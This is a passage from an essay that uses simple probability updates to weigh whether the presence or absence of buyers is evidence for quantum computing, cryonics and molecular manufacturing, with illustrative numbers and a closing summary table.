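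Quantum computers, unlike fusion power stations, are already on sale. Three American manufacturers, IonQ, D-Wave and Rigetti, reported combined revenue of about $45 million for the third quarter of 2025. IonQ earned nearly $40 million of this, some of it from businesses it had bought, including a satellite company.

Many buyers of quantum computers are governments, universities and firms that want to learn how to use the machines. A research centre that wants a quantum computer to study gets what it paid for even if the machine never outperforms a laptop. The chance of seeing such sales might be 95% if quantum computing will eventually be profitable for its users and 80% if it won't. With those figures, the sales should raise a 50% estimate that it will be profitable to only 54%.

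A firm that saves money by using a quantum computer would be much better evidence, and a few have reported something like this. In 2025 D-Wave announced that the Turkish vehicle maker Ford Otosan was using its system to schedule production, and had cut scheduling time from 30 minutes to less than 5. But the system combines a quantum processor with ordinary computers. To know what the quantum part contributed, we would have to compare the system with the best ordinary scheduling program, not the one the factory used before.

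The same year, the bank HSBC reported that data from an IBM quantum computer had improved its predictions of whether bond trades would go through by up to 34%. The improvement disappeared when the researchers simulated the same calculation without the machine's errors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took this as a sign that the improvement had nothing to do with quantum computing. If it came from random errors, a bank could get those more cheaply without a quantum computer.

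The best evidence that quantum computers can outdo ordinary ones comes from tasks that nobody needs done. In October 2025 Google reported in *Nature* that its Willow chip had run a physics calculation about 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could. Another quantum computer could check the answer, which was impractical for many earlier demonstrations. Google suggested that the method could eventually help chemists work out the shapes of molecules, but its first trials on real molecules were small enough for ordinary computers to handle.

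Claims that quantum computers outperform ordinary ones can also weaken when other researchers improve the ordinary methods. In March 2025, D-Wave's researchers reported in *Science* that they had simulated magnetic materials in minutes, and that a supercomputer would need nearly a million years to do the same. Other physicists soon simulated some of the same cases on ordinary computers. D-Wave replied that they had not matched its hardest simulations.

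Even a real advantage may be worth little to a buyer. In *Applications and resource estimates for open system simulation on a quantum computer*, Mozgunov, Marshall and Anand (2024) tried to estimate the dollar value of particular calculations. Each year, an American magnet laboratory with a budget of $39 million studies 20–30 materials that cheaper methods cannot explain, so a calculation that replaced one of these studies would be worth about $2 million. But one of the materials changes over weeks, while its fastest internal motions are at least 100 billion times quicker. A quantum computer that followed every step using known methods would need something like a billion years.

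They also valued at $400 million a search for materials that can switch between conducting and blocking electricity, which could be useful in new kinds of computer chip. A quantum computer might do a simple version of one calculation in hours, but realistic versions at low temperatures seemed infeasible without better algorithms. The value would be the same if an ordinary computer did the job, so ordinary computers could take the market before quantum computers are ready.

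Mozgunov and colleagues expected buyers to wait at least ten years for solutions to such problems, and distrusted consultants' forecasts that quantum computing will be worth trillions. Some of these forecasts add up the revenue of every company that might use the technology and assume that it will raise that revenue by 1–9%. The resulting figure reflects hopes more than demand, and the consultants have a financial interest in it because they sell advice.

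Some people doubt that large quantum computers can work at all. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that errors will overwhelm them. Engineers try to prevent this by spreading each piece of information over many qubits, but the extra qubits introduce more errors. In 2024 Google reported that the error rate fell by about half each time it enlarged its grid of qubits, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 and then to 7 × 7. This is direct evidence against Kalai's view, though useful programs will need far larger grids.

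If profitable quantum computing is possible, there might be a 10% chance that some firm would have demonstrated a clear saving by now. If it is impossible, there might still be a 1% chance that a firm would seem to have done so. On these assumptions, the lack of a well-supported case lowers a 50% estimate that it is possible to 48%. The missing algorithms are stronger evidence for a sceptic to cite than the lack of customers.

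### Cryonics

By the mid-2020s, cryonics organisations had preserved roughly 600 people at very low temperatures, and several thousand more had signed up. The two largest, Alcor in Arizona and the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, each stored more than 200.

Alcor charged about $220,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head. The Cryonics Institute charged $28,000 or more for a body, but that price did not include an emergency team like the one Alcor provides. Many members pay through life insurance, which makes the cost much easier to afford for someone who joins young.

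Critics have cited both the fact that cryonics has customers and the fact that it has so few. Hansson, who focuses more on the first, considers the chance of revival "practically indistinguishable from nil" and explains the customers partly by the distant date of the promised result. That is a good explanation of how a useless service could keep its customers, but it would apply equally to a service that worked, because people who bought it in 2026 would not yet know that it did.

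The economist Robin Hanson, who has signed up for cryonics himself, is more interested in why so few people join. He argues that joining is very difficult socially. To a husband or wife, it can look like buying a one-way ticket to a distant country and leaving the family behind. Hanson's own wife, who worked in a hospice, disliked his plan. In 2008 three writers sympathetic to cryonics collected cases of men who had given it up, or never joined, because their partners objected. They called this the "hostile wife phenomenon".

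Those cases don't show how common the problem is, and many people without an objecting spouse don't sign up either. Most of them have probably never thought seriously about cryonics or expect it to fail. Even if Hanson is entirely right, social pressure only explains why a method that works might have few customers, and it isn't evidence that cryonics works.

We can apply the rule to both facts. Cryonics might have a 95% chance of attracting at least a few hundred customers if people preserved today can be revived, and a 90% chance if they can't, because even a small hope of survival attracts some people. The existence of customers then raises a 50% estimate that they can be revived to 51%. Suppose also that cryonics had only a 5% chance of being popular by now if it worked and a 3% chance if it didn't. Its unpopularity then lowers a 50% estimate to 49.5%. Someone who starts at 1% should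 stay very close to 1% in either case.

Biology is a better guide. Ice crystals damage cells during freezing, so cryonics organisations replace much of the body's water with chemicals that harden like glass instead. In 2009 researchers reported that they had cooled a rabbit's kidney this way, rewarmed it and put it back. The rabbit lived on that kidney alone until the experiment ended 48 days later. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota cooled rat kidneys in a similar way, stored them for up to 100 days, then rewarmed and transplanted them.

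A human brain is much larger than a rat's kidney, and reviving a person would require preserving whatever holds their memories and personality. The chemicals are also toxic, and many patients' brains go without oxygen before cooling begins. Nobody has revived a whole mammal from such temperatures. These are strong reasons for pessimism about people now in storage, but weaker reasons to think that no preservation method could ever work, which Hansson's definition requires for cryonics to count as a pseudotechnology.

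Transplants could eventually provide a more useful market test. If hospitals regularly paid for stored kidneys, that would be evidence for part of what cryonics requires, because they would find out within days whether each kidney worked.

### Molecular manufacturing

The American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper and made it famous in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined molecule-sized machines that would build products by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions, as a factory robot guides a part, whereas chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide at random. In principle, the machines could build strong materials such as diamond with almost every atom in its intended position.

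Nobody sells anything made by molecular manufacturing. The word "nanotechnology", which Drexler popularised, now covers a large market in products such as coatings, sunscreens and computer chips with very small features. Sales of these products are not evidence for his proposal, because manufacturers make them by other means.

Drexler set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). One obvious worry is that heat makes everything at this scale shake, so a molecular arm might miss its target. For an arm with stiffness s at temperature T, the typical error in one direction is:

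**σ = √(kT/s)**

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart. The arm would be off by more than 0.1 nanometres about once in a million attempts. With a stiffness of 1 newton per metre, it would be off by more than that about one time in eight.

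So heat does not rule out the idea, but it makes the design very difficult. Even at one error in a million, a part with a billion atoms would have about a thousand in the wrong place. The calculation also does not show that the molecules would react as intended once the arm had brought them together.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, attacked the proposal on that point. He argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so a machine would need several "fingers" to control them. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to a finger and not come off.

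Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003, he pointed to the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins. It adds one amino acid at a time in a programmed order, without a finger on every atom.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but asked what it could make. He said such molecules need water, which rules out making materials like steel and silicon. He thought that without enzymes or ribosomes, pushing two molecules together would rarely produce the intended reaction. Drexler answered that his factories would use rigid machinery instead of enzymes. The two men ended by accusing each other of misleading the public.

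Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was criticising a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's claim about water was also too broad, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in other liquids. But his demand for the actual chemistry was reasonable. The ribosome shows that molecular machines can build things to a plan, but not that they can build diamond, or copies of themselves, out of rigid parts in a vacuum.

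In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council similarly concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed that molecular manufacturing systems would eventually achieve. It recommended funding experiments.

Researchers have shown that some of the basic steps are possible. In 2003, before the published exchange, a Japanese team used the sharp tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. In 2008 a related team swapped tin and silicon atoms one by one to write the letters "Si". These experiments disprove the strongest version of Smalley's objection, that mechanical force cannot control individual bonds.

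In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecule that works more like a ribosome. It is a ring that moves along a track, picks up three amino acids and joins them in order. It worked in an organic solvent rather than water, and took many hours to join the three amino acids, while a ribosome can add several in a second.

None of these devices can build another machine, and placing a dozen atoms is far from running a factory. The American company Zyvex was founded in 1997 to build Drexler's machines, but later sold equipment that removes individual hydrogen atoms from silicon, mainly for research into quantum devices. Its customers are evidence that scientists find this precision useful, but they are not buying molecular manufacturing.

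If Drexler's machines are possible, there might be a 2% chance that somebody would already be selling their products, since few people have worked on them and the necessary tools do not exist. If they are impossible, the chance of apparent sales might be 0.1%. As with fusion, the absence of sales barely changes the estimate, lowering a 50% probability that the machines are possible to 49.5%. A workable sequence of reactions, or a proof that an essential reaction cannot happen, should change it far more.

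### Where a first paying user would be strong evidence

The absence of buyers hardly affects any of these estimates, but the arrival of the right buyer could.

| Claim (illustrative numbers) | Buyer to look for | d | f | No such buyer: 50% becomes | Such a buyer: 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fusion plant can supply surplus electricity | A company paying for that surplus | 0.02 | 0.001 | 49.5% | 95% |
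| Quantum computers can be profitable to use | A firm that saves money compared with the best ordinary method | 0.1 | 0.01 | 48% | 91% |
| People preserved today can be revived | A few hundred people paying for preservation | 0.95 | 0.9 | 33% | 51% |
| Drexler's machines can be built | A buyer of something that only they could make | 0.02 | 0.001 | 49.5% | 95% |

For cryonics, the 33% is hypothetical, because cryonics already has customers. Any number of new customers would add little evidence that it works, since none of them can check the result.

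A sale of fusion electricity would be convincing evidence that the technology works only if someone measured all the electricity entering and leaving the plant. Helion could generate electricity from fusion, and even sell some, while its machine used more than it produced. An honest measurement of a surplus would settle whether the plant can produce more than it uses, before any sale. A sale would then be useful mainly as evidence about cost, especially if the buyer renewed the contract and owned no shares in the seller.

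Molecular manufacturing is similar, because a laboratory could examine the first product atom by atom before anyone bought it. A buyer could tell us more about quantum computing. Physicists can show that a quantum computer beats every known ordinary method at some calculation, but not that anyone has a profitable use for the answer. A firm that kept paying for the machine after a fair comparison with ordinary computers would provide evidence of such a use.
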